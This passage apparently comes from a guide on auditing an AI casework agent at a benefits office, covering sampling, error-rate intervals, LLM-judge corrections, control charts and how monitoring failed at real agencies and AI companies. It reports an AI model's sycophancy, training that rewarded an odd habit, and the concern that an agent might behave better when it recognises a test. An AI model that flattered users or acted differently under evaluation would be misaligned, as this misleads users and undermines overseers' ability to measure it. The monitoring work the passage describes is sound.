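Reviewers open a case only after the agent has closed it, so the agent cannot have behaved better because it recognised a test. The benefits office can't rework all 8,500 cases that its agent closes in a month, so it reviews a few hundred. What it learns from them depends on how it picks them, how the reviewers work, and what it infers about the cases nobody opened.

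### How to pick the cases

In a simple random sample, every closed case has the same chance of being selected. If the office draws 200 of the month's 8,500 closed cases, that chance is 1 in 42.5, so each wrong case in the sample represents 42.5 wrong cases in the month. If reviewers find eight wrong cases in the sample, the estimate for the month is 8 × 42.5 = 340 wrong cases, or 4% of the total.

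The chances do not have to be equal, as long as the office knows them. The estimated number of wrong cases is

Σ 1/π,

where the sum covers the wrong cases in the sample and π is the chance that each one had of being selected.

This rule also applies to a stratified sample, which draws separately from each group, as in the earlier survey of clients who are and aren't comfortable online. Suppose 1,000 of the closed cases concern clients with more than one job, and the office draws 100 of those and 100 of the other 7,500. Reviewers find 19 errors in the first group and two in the second. Each case had a 1 in 10 chance of selection in the first group and 1 in 75 in the second, so the estimated total is 19 × 10 + 2 × 75 = 340 errors, or 4% of all 8,500 cases. The raw share of errors in the sample, 21 out of 200 or 10.5%, is far too high because half the sample came from the smaller group, where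 errors were more common.

This estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample of 200. Its advantage is that the office also learns the agent's error rate on cases with several jobs, which is about 19% (95% confidence interval 13% to 28%).

A risk-targeted sample consists of cases that look likely to be wrong. The error-finding program described earlier flagged 500 closed cases, of which 200 were wrong. Reviewing those 500 corrects many errors, but it doesn't show how many there are in total. The other 8,000 cases had no chance of being selected, so weighting the sample can't account for them.

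The office can fix this by also reviewing a random sample of 400 of the 8,000 unflagged cases. If reviewers find seven errors there, each represents 20 errors among the unflagged cases, so the estimated total is 200 + 7 × 20 = 340. The 95% interval runs from about 3.2% to 5.7% of all closed cases, about as narrow as a random sample of 900 would give. The office can also correct the 207 errors found in the combined sample, compared with only about 36 in 900 random cases.

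An office can accidentally give some cases no chance of being selected. If it reviews fifty of the cases that closed on Friday each week, it leaves out every case that closed on another day. If the payroll system is slow on Mondays, the office will never see the errors this causes. A sample of closed cases also omits cases the agent has left open for months.

Reviewers may be unable to finish some of the selected cases, for example because a document is missing. If they complete 180 of 200 cases and find errors in eight, the error rate for the full sample is between 4%, if none of the 20 incomplete cases has an error, and 14%, if all of them do. Replacing the incomplete cases with easier ones would hide that uncertainty.

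### What eight errors in 200 show

The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 6.7% for eight errors in 200. It works poorly when errors are rare, and with no errors at all it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which Yu and colleagues used for their benchmark scores, avoids this problem. Its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

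where *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96. For eight errors in 200, the interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%, or roughly 170 to 650 wrong decisions a month.

If reviewers find no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% by the 3/*n* rule, or 85 wrong payments a month. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit of 1.3%.

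The office needs to review about 1,500 cases to estimate an error rate of 4% to within one percentage point. It could review 125 a month and report an annual figure, but a bad month would not be visible in that figure.

### Reviewers who see the agent's answer

A reviewer can check the agent's decision or decide the case without seeing it. Checking is faster, but people who see a proposed answer tend to accept it. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions from 75% to 30%. When reviewers miss errors for this reason, the agent looks better than it is.

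Which method gives the better estimate depends partly on how much time the office has. Suppose 4% of cases contain an error. A check takes 15 minutes and catches 60% of errors, while a blind decision takes 45 minutes and catches them all once a colleague has settled any disagreement. In 50 hours, the office can check 200 cases or decide 67 blind. Checking gives an average estimate of 2.4%, which is 1.6 points too low, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Blind decisions give the correct 4% on average, but with a standard error of 2.4 points. With only 50 hours, checking will usually give the closer estimate.

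Over a year, the office could check 2,400 cases or decide 800 blind. The standard error falls to 0.3 points for checks and 0.7 for blind decisions, but the estimate from checks is still 1.6 points too low. The office should therefore use blind decisions for its annual error rate. It can still use quick checks to find and correct individual errors.

A blind reviewer should see the evidence that was on file when the agent decided, including the client's messages, but not the agent's reasoning or the final payment. If the agent never asked an important question, the file will lack the answer, and the reviewer may reach the same wrong result. Reviewers should therefore phone the client or employer for some cases instead of relying on the file.

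### When reviewers disagree

When a blind reviewer and the agent disagree, the reviewer may be wrong, as can also happen in a replay test. A second reviewer should settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent.

Some cases have no single right answer. The US veterans' department has acknowledged that equally competent officials could review the same evidence and decide differently, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. An office can record such cases as arguable. If reviewers find six clear errors and five arguable decisions in 200 cases, the office should report that 3% were clearly wrong and that the figure rises to 5.5% if every arguable decision counts as an error.

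Reviewers can agree on most cases and still disagree about most of the errors. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), a study of how agents misuse software tools, raters agreed on 95% of labels for one rare fault, but kappa was only 0.23. The most useful figure for a manager is how often both reviewers call a case wrong when at least one of them does. In the earlier example, this was 15 of 65 cases, or 23%, although the two reviewers agreed on 95% of all cases.

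Two reviewers can also help to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose each finds 12 confirmed errors in the same 400 cases, including nine that both found. Each reviewer caught nine of the other's 12, or 75%. If each also caught 75% of all errors, there were 12/0.75 = 16. Together they found 15, so they probably missed one. This estimate assumes that they miss errors independently, but both will tend to miss the difficult ones, so the true total is probably higher.

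### LLM judges when errors are rare

As in the search for missed escalations, an LLM judge can grade all 8,500 cases, but its false alarms can easily outnumber the agent's errors. In the comparison with an expert on *CXBench* traces, the judge caught 83 of 93 failures (89.25%) and passed 23 of 27 sound cases (85.19%). If the benefits office used a judge with these rates when 4% of cases were wrong, it would get this result:

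| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 303 | 1,209 | 1,512 |
| Passed by the judge | 37 | 6,951 | 6,988 |
| Total | 340 | 8,160 | 8,500 |

The judge flags 17.8% of cases, more than four times the true error rate, and about four out of five flags are false. On the *CXBench* traces, 95% of its flags were right, but the expert had failed 93 of those 120 traces. Here sound cases outnumber wrong ones by 24 to one, so even a moderate false alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

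The flag rate also changes little when the agent improves. If the agent halved its error rate to 2%, the judge would still flag 16.3% of cases.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

An office that knows how often its judge errs can work back to the true rate. Let *e* be the share of cases that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong cases that the judge flags, and *f* the share of sound cases that it flags. The share it flags overall is

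*F* = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*).

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The result is 4% when *F* is 17.79%, *s* is 89.25% and *f* is 14.81%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If the judge flags fewer than 14.81% of cases, the formula gives a negative error rate, because of either chance or a wrong value of *f*.

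The correction is only as good as the estimates of *s* and *f*. Its approximate standard error is

√[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *e*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*),

where *n* is the number of cases that only the judge has graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and wrong cases that experts have also graded. When errors are rare, the term with *m*₀ usually matters most. The *CXBench* comparison included only 27 sound cases, so the judge's true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

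With those numbers, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points. Even after grading every case in the month, the office could conclude only that the error rate was between zero and about 21%. Reviewing 200 random cases without a judge gives a standard error of 1.4 points.

### A few human labels and many machine ones

If people have to review some cases anyway, the judge is worth using only if it adds something to their results. Newer methods start from the human error rate and use the judge to adjust it. The best known is prediction-powered inference (PPI), and a refined version, PPI++, estimates the error rate as

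*h* + λ × (*F*ᵣ − *F*ₕ),

where *h* is the share of errors that people found in their sample, *F*ₕ is the share of that sample that the judge flags, and *F*ᵣ is the share it flags among the remaining cases. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Plain PPI always sets it to 1.

For example, reviewers find 4% of their 200 cases wrong. The judge flags 22% of the 200 reviewed cases but only 17.5% of the rest, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad cases. With λ at 0.2, the estimate falls to 4% + 0.2 × (17.5% − 22%) = 3.1%.

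Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variances of these methods and prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Applying their formulas to the benefits office, with 200 random cases reviewed by people and 8,300 graded only by the judge, gives these approximate standard errors:

| Method | Standard error |
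|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.4 points |
| PPI | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 1.3 points |

With this judge, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge entirely. PPI++ helps slightly, because it gives the judge a weight of only about 0.2. The gain equals that from reviewing about 33 more cases by hand. If the judge raised false alarms in only 1% of sound cases, the 200 reviews would be as useful as more than 600 reviews without the judge. An office should therefore work on reducing false alarms before trying to catch the last few errors.

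Lee and colleagues also worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than human reviews alone. If the judge is equally accurate on wrong and sound cases, and the office has unlimited machine labels, the judge must be about 97% accurate at an error rate of 4%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough at any error rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

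They still prefer that correction because it works even if wrong cases are much more common in the reviewed set than among live cases, provided that the judge's error rate on wrong cases and its error rate on sound cases are each the same in both. PPI and PPI++ need a representative reviewed set. An office that draws its 200 cases at random from the current month meets this requirement and can use PPI++. An office that has only an old or hand-picked set must rely on the assumption about the judge's error rates.

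That assumption may fail when the agent changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to the confident conclusion that the worse one was better.

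Suppose the benefits agent's new version writes longer messages, which raises the judge's false alarm rate by two percentage points. If the office keeps using the old correction, the agent's estimated error rate rises from 4% to 6.6% even though its decisions are no worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before reusing a correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of cases.

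The office can also use the judge's flags to choose which cases to review. If people review a random 109 of the 1,512 flagged cases and a random 91 of the 6,988 others, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points, the same as from reviewing about 450 random cases from the whole month. But the 91 will often contain no errors, and by the 3/*n* rule there could then still be up to about 230 wrong cases among those the judge passed.

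For very rare failures, even this design may need too many reviews. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a model's failures more common, labels 1,024 of its outputs, and uses the labels to estimate the original failure rate. Its estimates matched direct counts for failures as rare as a few in 100,000, but were far off when the amplified failures didn't include the kinds that occur normally. The method requires generating new outputs, so it suits testing before release better than reviewing closed cases.

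### Fifteen years of quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Random selection and expert reviewers do not guarantee a useful review. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides veterans' appeals against decisions about their benefits. For nearly 15 years, staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that courts reversed or sent back.

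*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the later outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed drafts, using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. The two groups were comparable because drafts were selected for review at random. Review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data can't explain the result.

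Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because reporting high accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. Every error the reviewers recorded lowered the Board's published score. The same researchers argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues) that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. One of them, David Ames, a former chief of quality review at the Board, called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, 2019).

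According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the Board of Veterans' Appeals reported 94% accuracy for 2018, when it decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) later described the Board's review process. Each month the Board reviewed about 137 cases from its old appeals system and 164 from its new one. It stated a monthly margin of error of about five percentage points, which is correct for samples of that size when accuracy is around 90%. But the margin covers only chance differences between samples, not how reviewers define an error, so an accuracy figure can be statistically sound and still misleading.

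The reviewers counted only errors they considered "undebatable". When one of them suspected an error, most of the team and its chief had to agree before it counted. Drafts in which nobody suspected an error did not get this second review.

Rechecking only the recorded errors lowers the measured error rate, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and reviewers miss ten of those but wrongly mark ten sound decisions as errors. These mistakes cancel out, so the measured rate is still 10%. If a committee then rechecks only the 100 recorded errors and correctly removes the ten false ones, the rate falls to 9%. An office should recheck a random sample of the passes as well as the recorded errors.

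Judges were also free to leave errors uncorrected, and the Board did not monitor whether they corrected them. GAO could not verify the accuracy rates for two of four years because the Board had lost data. GAO recommended that the Board study how consistently its judges decide, but the Board disagreed. In 2002, GAO had already criticised the lack of such checks.

The experiment tested whether review reduced appeals and court reversals, so it does not show that every kind of quality review fails. Courts often send cases back because the explanation is inadequate, which doesn't mean that the result was wrong. But the Board intended the programme to reduce appeals and reversals. A benefits office can run the same test by randomly choosing which cases get a review before payment, then comparing corrections and appeals between the two groups a few months later.

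### SNAP quality control

The quality control system for SNAP is larger and has stronger consequences. Each month, states review a random sample of households. Their reviewers interview the household and check its circumstances independently, so they can find errors that are not visible in the file. Federal reviewers recheck a random subset, and the official error rate adjusts each state's figure for the differences they find. This adjustment resembles PPI++, with state reviewers in place of an LLM judge.

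The payment error rate is a share of money. It adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they cannot cancel out. USDA (2026), the department that runs the programme, reports a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. Most errors are unintentional, so the rate is not a measure of fraud.

A recheck does not always stop people from biasing a review of their own work. In 2017, Virginia, Wisconsin and Alaska each paid millions of dollars to settle federal allegations that they had biased their reviews to report lower error rates. According to the government, the methods of a consultant they used included giving extra scrutiny to cases with apparent errors to remove the errors. USDA published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it could not rely on the states' data.

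The incentive to do this will soon become much stronger. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefit itself. From fiscal year 2028, which starts in October 2027, most states with an error rate of 6% or more will pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost, depending on the rate. They can choose to use their 2025 or 2026 error rate, Grocery Dive reports. Only ten states were below 6% in 2025, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*.

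For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, a small change in the sample that pushes its estimated rate over the 6% line would therefore cost $100 million. If the state's true rate is 5.5% and the estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points, it has about a one in five chance of crossing the line by bad luck. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly. CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out that the law also delays the cost by up to two years for states with particularly high rates. A state just above the line may therefore have to pay before a much less accurate one.

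Several states have turned to AI to lower their payment error rates. Michigan's system, MiCARA, looks for likely errors before a caseworker approves a case. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. State officials have not disclosed how often its flags are wrong. Nevada spent about $1 million on a program that assigns risk scores. The vendor says the program helped caseworkers find $130,000 in overpayments a month during its first two months.

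Neither state's results show whether the overall error rate fell. The random quality control sample could show this if the state used the tool on a randomly chosen half of its cases and compared the two halves. The comparison should also include denied applications, because the main payment error rate leaves out eligible people who were wrongly refused. A tool that leads caseworkers to demand more proof could lower that rate while more families go without food. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the ACLU wants evidence of how the tool performs on complicated applications and on those from second-language speakers.

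People can easily misread the effect of such a tool. In Florida, for example, the unofficial SNAP error rate rose from 14.49% for the period through March to 14.61% through May. The state's AI system cannot have caused this rise, because the state signed the vendor's contract only on September 11. But WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) says that the legislature's effort to reduce errors, which included $4 million for an AI vendor, appears to have had the opposite effect.

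### What the UK's Targeted Case Reviews cannot estimate

Britain's DWP reviews selected claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, in a programme called Targeted Case Review. It is testing a machine learning model to help choose the claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites Administrative Fairness Lab research showing that 21% of reviews identify a payment error.

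This figure is the precision of the selection. It doesn't mean that 21% of Universal Credit payments are wrong. If the department had reviewed 10% of all claims and found errors in 21% of them, the share of all claims that were wrong could be from 2.1%, if all the unreviewed claims were right, to 92.1%, if they were all wrong. The department estimates fraud and error for the benefit as a whole from a separate random sample.

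A change in the 21% would also be hard to interpret. It would rise if the model got better at finding errors, even if the total number of errors stayed the same, and fall if the DWP expanded the reviews to less suspicious claims. To judge the model, the DWP could use it to select the claims for a random half of the reviews, use the existing method for the other half, and compare how many errors each finds.

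Targeted reviews can also mislead reviewers about who makes errors. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. If reviewers examine twice as many claims from one group, they will find about twice as many errors in that group even if all groups have the same error rate. A model trained on those results may then select that group even more often. Including some randomly chosen claims from every group would provide a fair comparison and new training data.

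The DWP says the programme has saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. Reviewers can count the errors they correct, but the saving also depends on how long each error would have lasted without a review, which a targeted sample cannot show. The department could estimate this by delaying some randomly selected reviews and recording how many errors disappear by themselves, though underpaid clients would then wait longer to be paid correctly.

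### Appeals and complaints

The office doesn't have to select cases for appeal, since clients choose which decisions to challenge. But because clients choose, the share of appealed decisions that are overturned is a poor measure of the error rate. Clients rarely appeal an overpayment, and those who appeal a refusal may have stronger cases, more help or more energy than those who don't.

The share of appealed decisions that are overturned can reveal little about how many decisions are wrong overall. In Medicare Advantage, the part of the US health programme for older people that private insurers run, patients and doctors appeal about 12% of insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers fully or partly reverse about 80% of those, according to recent figures from the health policy organisation KFF. This does not mean that 80% of all refusals are mistaken, because most are never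 appealed.

Let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal and *o* the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reaches the right answer, the share of refusals that are wrong lies between

*a* × *o* and *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*).

The lower limit comes from assuming that every unappealed refusal was right, and the upper limit from assuming that they were all wrong. For Medicare Advantage, the limits are about 10% and 98%. Even the lower limit may be too high, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends evidence that the insurer had not seen.

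A random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed would narrow this range. Suppose reviewers examine 300 of them and find 15 wrong, or 5%. The overall estimate is then 9.6% + 0.88 × 5%, or 14%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 17%.

The same calculation explains how the Board of Veterans' Appeals could report high accuracy while losing most of its cases in court. GAO found that the court sent back about 80% of the Board decisions appealed to it over three years. If veterans had appealed 8% of decisions, at least 6.4% of all decisions would have had some fault. That minimum is consistent with the Board's reported accuracy, but the true accuracy could also have been much lower.

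Complaints are even harder to turn into a rate. Their number may rise because service got worse or because the office put a complaint form on its home page. They are more useful for finding kinds of error that reviewers have not thought to look for. If three clients complain that the agent counted a one-off bonus as monthly pay, the office should search all its closed cases for bonuses. It can then review a random sample of the cases it finds to estimate how common the error is among them.

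## Detecting change in performance over time

The benefits office can tell whether its agent has got worse only if it measures the same thing repeatedly and knows how much the result normally varies. The error rate and the number of complaints can rise without the agent getting worse.

Drift is a change over time in an agent's performance or in the conditions it depends on. Monitoring for drift does not detect constant errors. If an agent has always treated four weeks' pay as a month's, it produces about the same share of wrong payments every week, so its error rate stays flat. Reviewers can find that error by comparing the agent's decisions with reference decisions.

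The number of errors in a sample varies by chance even when the agent's performance hasn't changed. If the true error rate is 4% and reviewers draw 200 random cases a week, they will find between 3 and 13 errors in about 96% of weeks. A rise from 5 errors one week to 12 the next may therefore be due to chance, even if it looks alarming. A manager who rewrites the agent's instructions after every bad week will usually see fewer errors the next week and may wrongly credit the new instructions.

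### Sources of drift and their signals

| What changed | Example | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | More clients have several jobs | The share of each case type moves, but the error rate within each type does not |
| Rules | A new earnings limit takes effect on 1 April | Errors begin on that date and repeat one mistake, such as using the old limit |
| Underlying model | The supplier replaces or reconfigures the model | Fixed test cases give different results although the office has changed nothing |
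| Prompts and tools | The office tells the agent to write shorter letters, or a payroll lookup starts to time out | Fixed test results change right after the office's own release, or the log shows more failed tool calls |
| Client behaviour | Clients paste in messages that a chatbot wrote | Errors rise within case types while fixed test results hold steady, and clients' messages change in length or wording |
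| Reviewers or LLM judge | Reviewers become stricter after a training course | They give new verdicts on old cases |

To use these signals, the office needs a dated log of every change to its rules, prompts, tools and model versions. It also needs to check its reviewers regularly, for example by hiding 20 settled cases among each week's new ones and seeing whether the reviewers still reach the same verdicts. It could have an LLM judge regrade the same few hundred old traces each month. Those traces don't change, so if the judge flags more of them than before, the judge has changed.

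### How a changed case mix moves the error rate

In the earlier example of a stratified sample, the agent got 19% of payments wrong for clients with several jobs and 2% for everyone else. Suppose that in December, when shops hire temporary staff, the number of closed cases for clients with several jobs doubles but the total number of closed cases stays the same.

| | Cases, normal month | Wrong | Cases, December | Wrong |
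|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 7,500 | 150 (2%) | 6,500 | 130 (2%) |
| Several jobs | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 2,000 | 380 (19%) |
| All | 8,500 | 340 (4%) | 8,500 | 510 (6%) |

The overall error rate rises by half, although the agent is just as accurate on each type of case. An office can remove the effect of the mix by calculating a standardised rate,

Σ *w* × *e*,

where *e* is this month's error rate for a case type and *w* is that type's share of cases in a normal month. For December this gives 4%, the same as before. The standardised rate shows that nobody needs to look for a fault in the new model version. It does not help the 170 additional clients with wrong payments, and the office may still decide to send cases with several jobs to caseworkers until the agent handles them better.

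A changed mix of clients can also hide a real decline in performance. If only 500 clients have several jobs in February, and the error rates rise to 25% for them and 2.5% for everyone else, the agent makes 325 errors in 8,500 cases. The overall rate falls to 3.8%, but the standardised rate rises to 5.1%.

OpenAI found both effects when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Responses in that personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. After OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, the model then in use mentioned goblins less often. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had the personality but mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, so that rise came from the model itself.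 OpenAI traced it to training that had rewarded goblin metaphors.

The habit also grew over several versions. Its prevalence did not look especially alarming after the first rise, in November 2025. An office that compares each version only with the previous one can miss such slow change, so it should also compare each version with a fixed starting point.

### Control charts

A control chart shows whether a week's result is too far from normal to be a plausible accident. The office makes one in four steps:

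1. It estimates the normal error rate, *p*₀, from a period without known problems. Here *p*₀ is 4%.
2. Each week it reviews *n* random cases, here 200, and plots the share that are wrong.
3. It draws an upper limit three standard errors above the normal rate.
4. It investigates any week above the limit.

The limit is

*p*₀ + 3 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

or about 8.2%. In 200 cases this means 16.3 errors, so an alarm requires at least 17. The matching lower limit would be below zero, so the chart has none.

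The chance of an alarm in one week, if the true error rate is *p*, is the sum of

C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

over every *k* from 17 to 200. At 4% the result is 0.30%. Since each week is a new draw, the average wait is one divided by this chance, which means a false alarm about every 330 weeks, or once in more than six years.

If the true rate rises to 6%, the weekly chance of an alarm is only 9.5%, and the average wait for one is 10.6 weeks. Half the time the alarm comes within seven weeks, but there is a 37% chance that it takes more than ten. The office's agent closes about 1,960 cases a week, so the rise causes 39 more wrong payments a week, or about 415 on average before the alarm.

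### Cumulative-sum charts

A control chart tests each week separately. Six weeks with 13 or 14 errors each would together be strong evidence of a change, but no single week would reach the limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from week to week.

To set one up, the office chooses the rise it wants to catch, here from 4% to 6%. It expects eight errors in a normal week and 12 after the rise, and takes the midpoint, 10. Each week it adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts 10. If the total falls below zero, the office resets it to zero, so a long good period cannot mask a later decline. As a formula,

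*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 10),

where *x*ₜ is the number of errors in week *t* and *S*ₜ the total at the end of it. The office raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. The six weeks below, which average 12 errors, would do so.

| Week | Errors | Errors minus 10 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | +4 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | +2 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | +1 | 9 |
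| 6 | 13 | +3 | 12 (alarm) |

Calculating the average wait takes more work than it does for a control chart, because the chance of an alarm depends on the current total. It requires solving ten equations, one for each total from 0 to 9. The next table compares the result with those for control charts with different limits.

| Rule for an alarm | Average wait for a false alarm at 4% | Average wait after a rise to 6% |
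|---|---|---|
| 14 or more errors in a week | 32 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| 15 or more | 66 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| 16 or more | 143 weeks | 6.7 weeks |
| 17 or more (three standard errors) | 330 weeks | 10.6 weeks |
| 18 or more | about 810 weeks | 17.5 weeks |
| CUSUM | about 400 weeks | 5.5 weeks |

Lowering the limit of a control chart shortens the delay but brings more false alarms. The CUSUM detects the rise in about half the time the three-standard-error chart takes, which spares roughly 200 clients a wrong payment, and it also gives slightly fewer false alarms. The week when the CUSUM's total was last zero is a rough estimate of when the trouble began, and the office can look up that week in its log.

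An ordinary control chart detects a large, sudden failure as well as a CUSUM does, or better. If the error rate jumped to 12%, the control chart would have about a 95% chance of raising an alarm in the first week, and the CUSUM about 84%. An office can run both on the same weekly sample without extra reviews, though together they raise more false alarms than either does alone.

All these figures depend on the normal rate being right. If the true rate is 5%, the control chart built for 4% raises an alarm about every 42 weeks without any change in the agent. A single sample of 200 cases is too small to estimate the normal rate reliably, and 25 weeks of samples would be much safer. Using separate charts for case types and groups of clients also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent charts, each with a false alarm every 330 weeks, the office would investigate one about every 16 weeks.

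A falling error rate is also worth charting, because it may mean that the agent has improved or that tired reviewers have stopped noticing its errors. The office can watch for a fall with a second CUSUM that adds up how far each week's error count is below a chosen number.

### Fixed test cases

A weekly sample shows that something has changed, but not what. Fixed test cases leave fewer possible causes because the clients' messages, the records and the reference decisions stay the same on every run. If the results change, the cause is most likely the model, the prompts, the tools, the grading or chance.

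The office should rerun the whole test set after every model update and every change to its own prompts or tools. It should also rerun the set on a schedule, because a supplier may change something without announcing it. Asking the supplier for a fixed model version helps, but it does not prevent faults in the servers that run that version. The tests should therefore reach the model by the same route as live cases.

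Suppose the agent passes 384 of 400 fixed cases. After an update, 20 cases that used to pass now fail, and eight that used to fail now pass, so its score drops from 96% to 93%. The formula for comparing the agent with caseworkers on the same files gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. With 100 cases and the same proportions of each result, the interval would run from a drop of 8 points to a gain of 2, and the office could not tell whether performance had changed.

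Some results will also change between runs of the same version. The office should run the current version several times and record how much its score varies, because nobody can measure this once the supplier has withdrawn that version.

Fixed cases also go out of date. When a rule changes, someone has to revise the reference decisions, or the agent will lose points for applying the new rule correctly. As in the release test, the office should withhold some of the cases from the developers, who could otherwise tune the agent to them. It should also add a few recent cases each month and report their results separately, so that results on the original cases remain comparable over time.

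Even a well-maintained set of fixed test cases cannot detect a change in how clients behave, because the clients in it never change. If the agent's score on those cases stays stable while its error rate in live work rises, this suggests that the cause is outside the agent.

### Degraded models that providers noticed late

AI companies have released or run degraded models without noticing at first, even though they have more data and engineers than a benefits office. The accounts below come mostly from the companies themselves and concern chatbots and coding agents, but a casework agent built on the same models can have the same faults.

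In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even by encouraging their anger or doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of the tests prepared in advance looked good, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reaction.

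The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began to withdraw the update on Monday. A benefits office could not count on noticing a problem that quickly, because it would have far fewer users and the fault would be less obvious. Better charts would not have helped before the release, because a chart can show changes only in what someone measures. An agent that had become too agreeable might accept weak excuses for late reports while its satisfaction scores went up.

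Later that year, three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some Claude models' answers worse, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). From August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

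Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to its tests, which gave noisy results and missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

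A fault that affects 0.8% of cases would barely show in the benefits office's weekly sample. Even if the agent got every affected case wrong, the overall error rate would rise only from 4% to about 4.8%, and the three-standard-error chart would take more than a year, on average, to raise an alarm. The office would be more likely to find such a fault by comparing error rates across servers, model versions or times of day, if its traces record those details.

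Complaints do not always lead to a single cause. In autumn 2025, users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, although the company's headline product figures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a week of full-time investigation found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. The investigation did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions and could make the model switch languages mid-sentence.

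Users were also holding more sessions long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell as this happened more often within a session. Performance could decline similarly in casework if clients began to keep one conversation open for weeks instead of starting a new one for each question.

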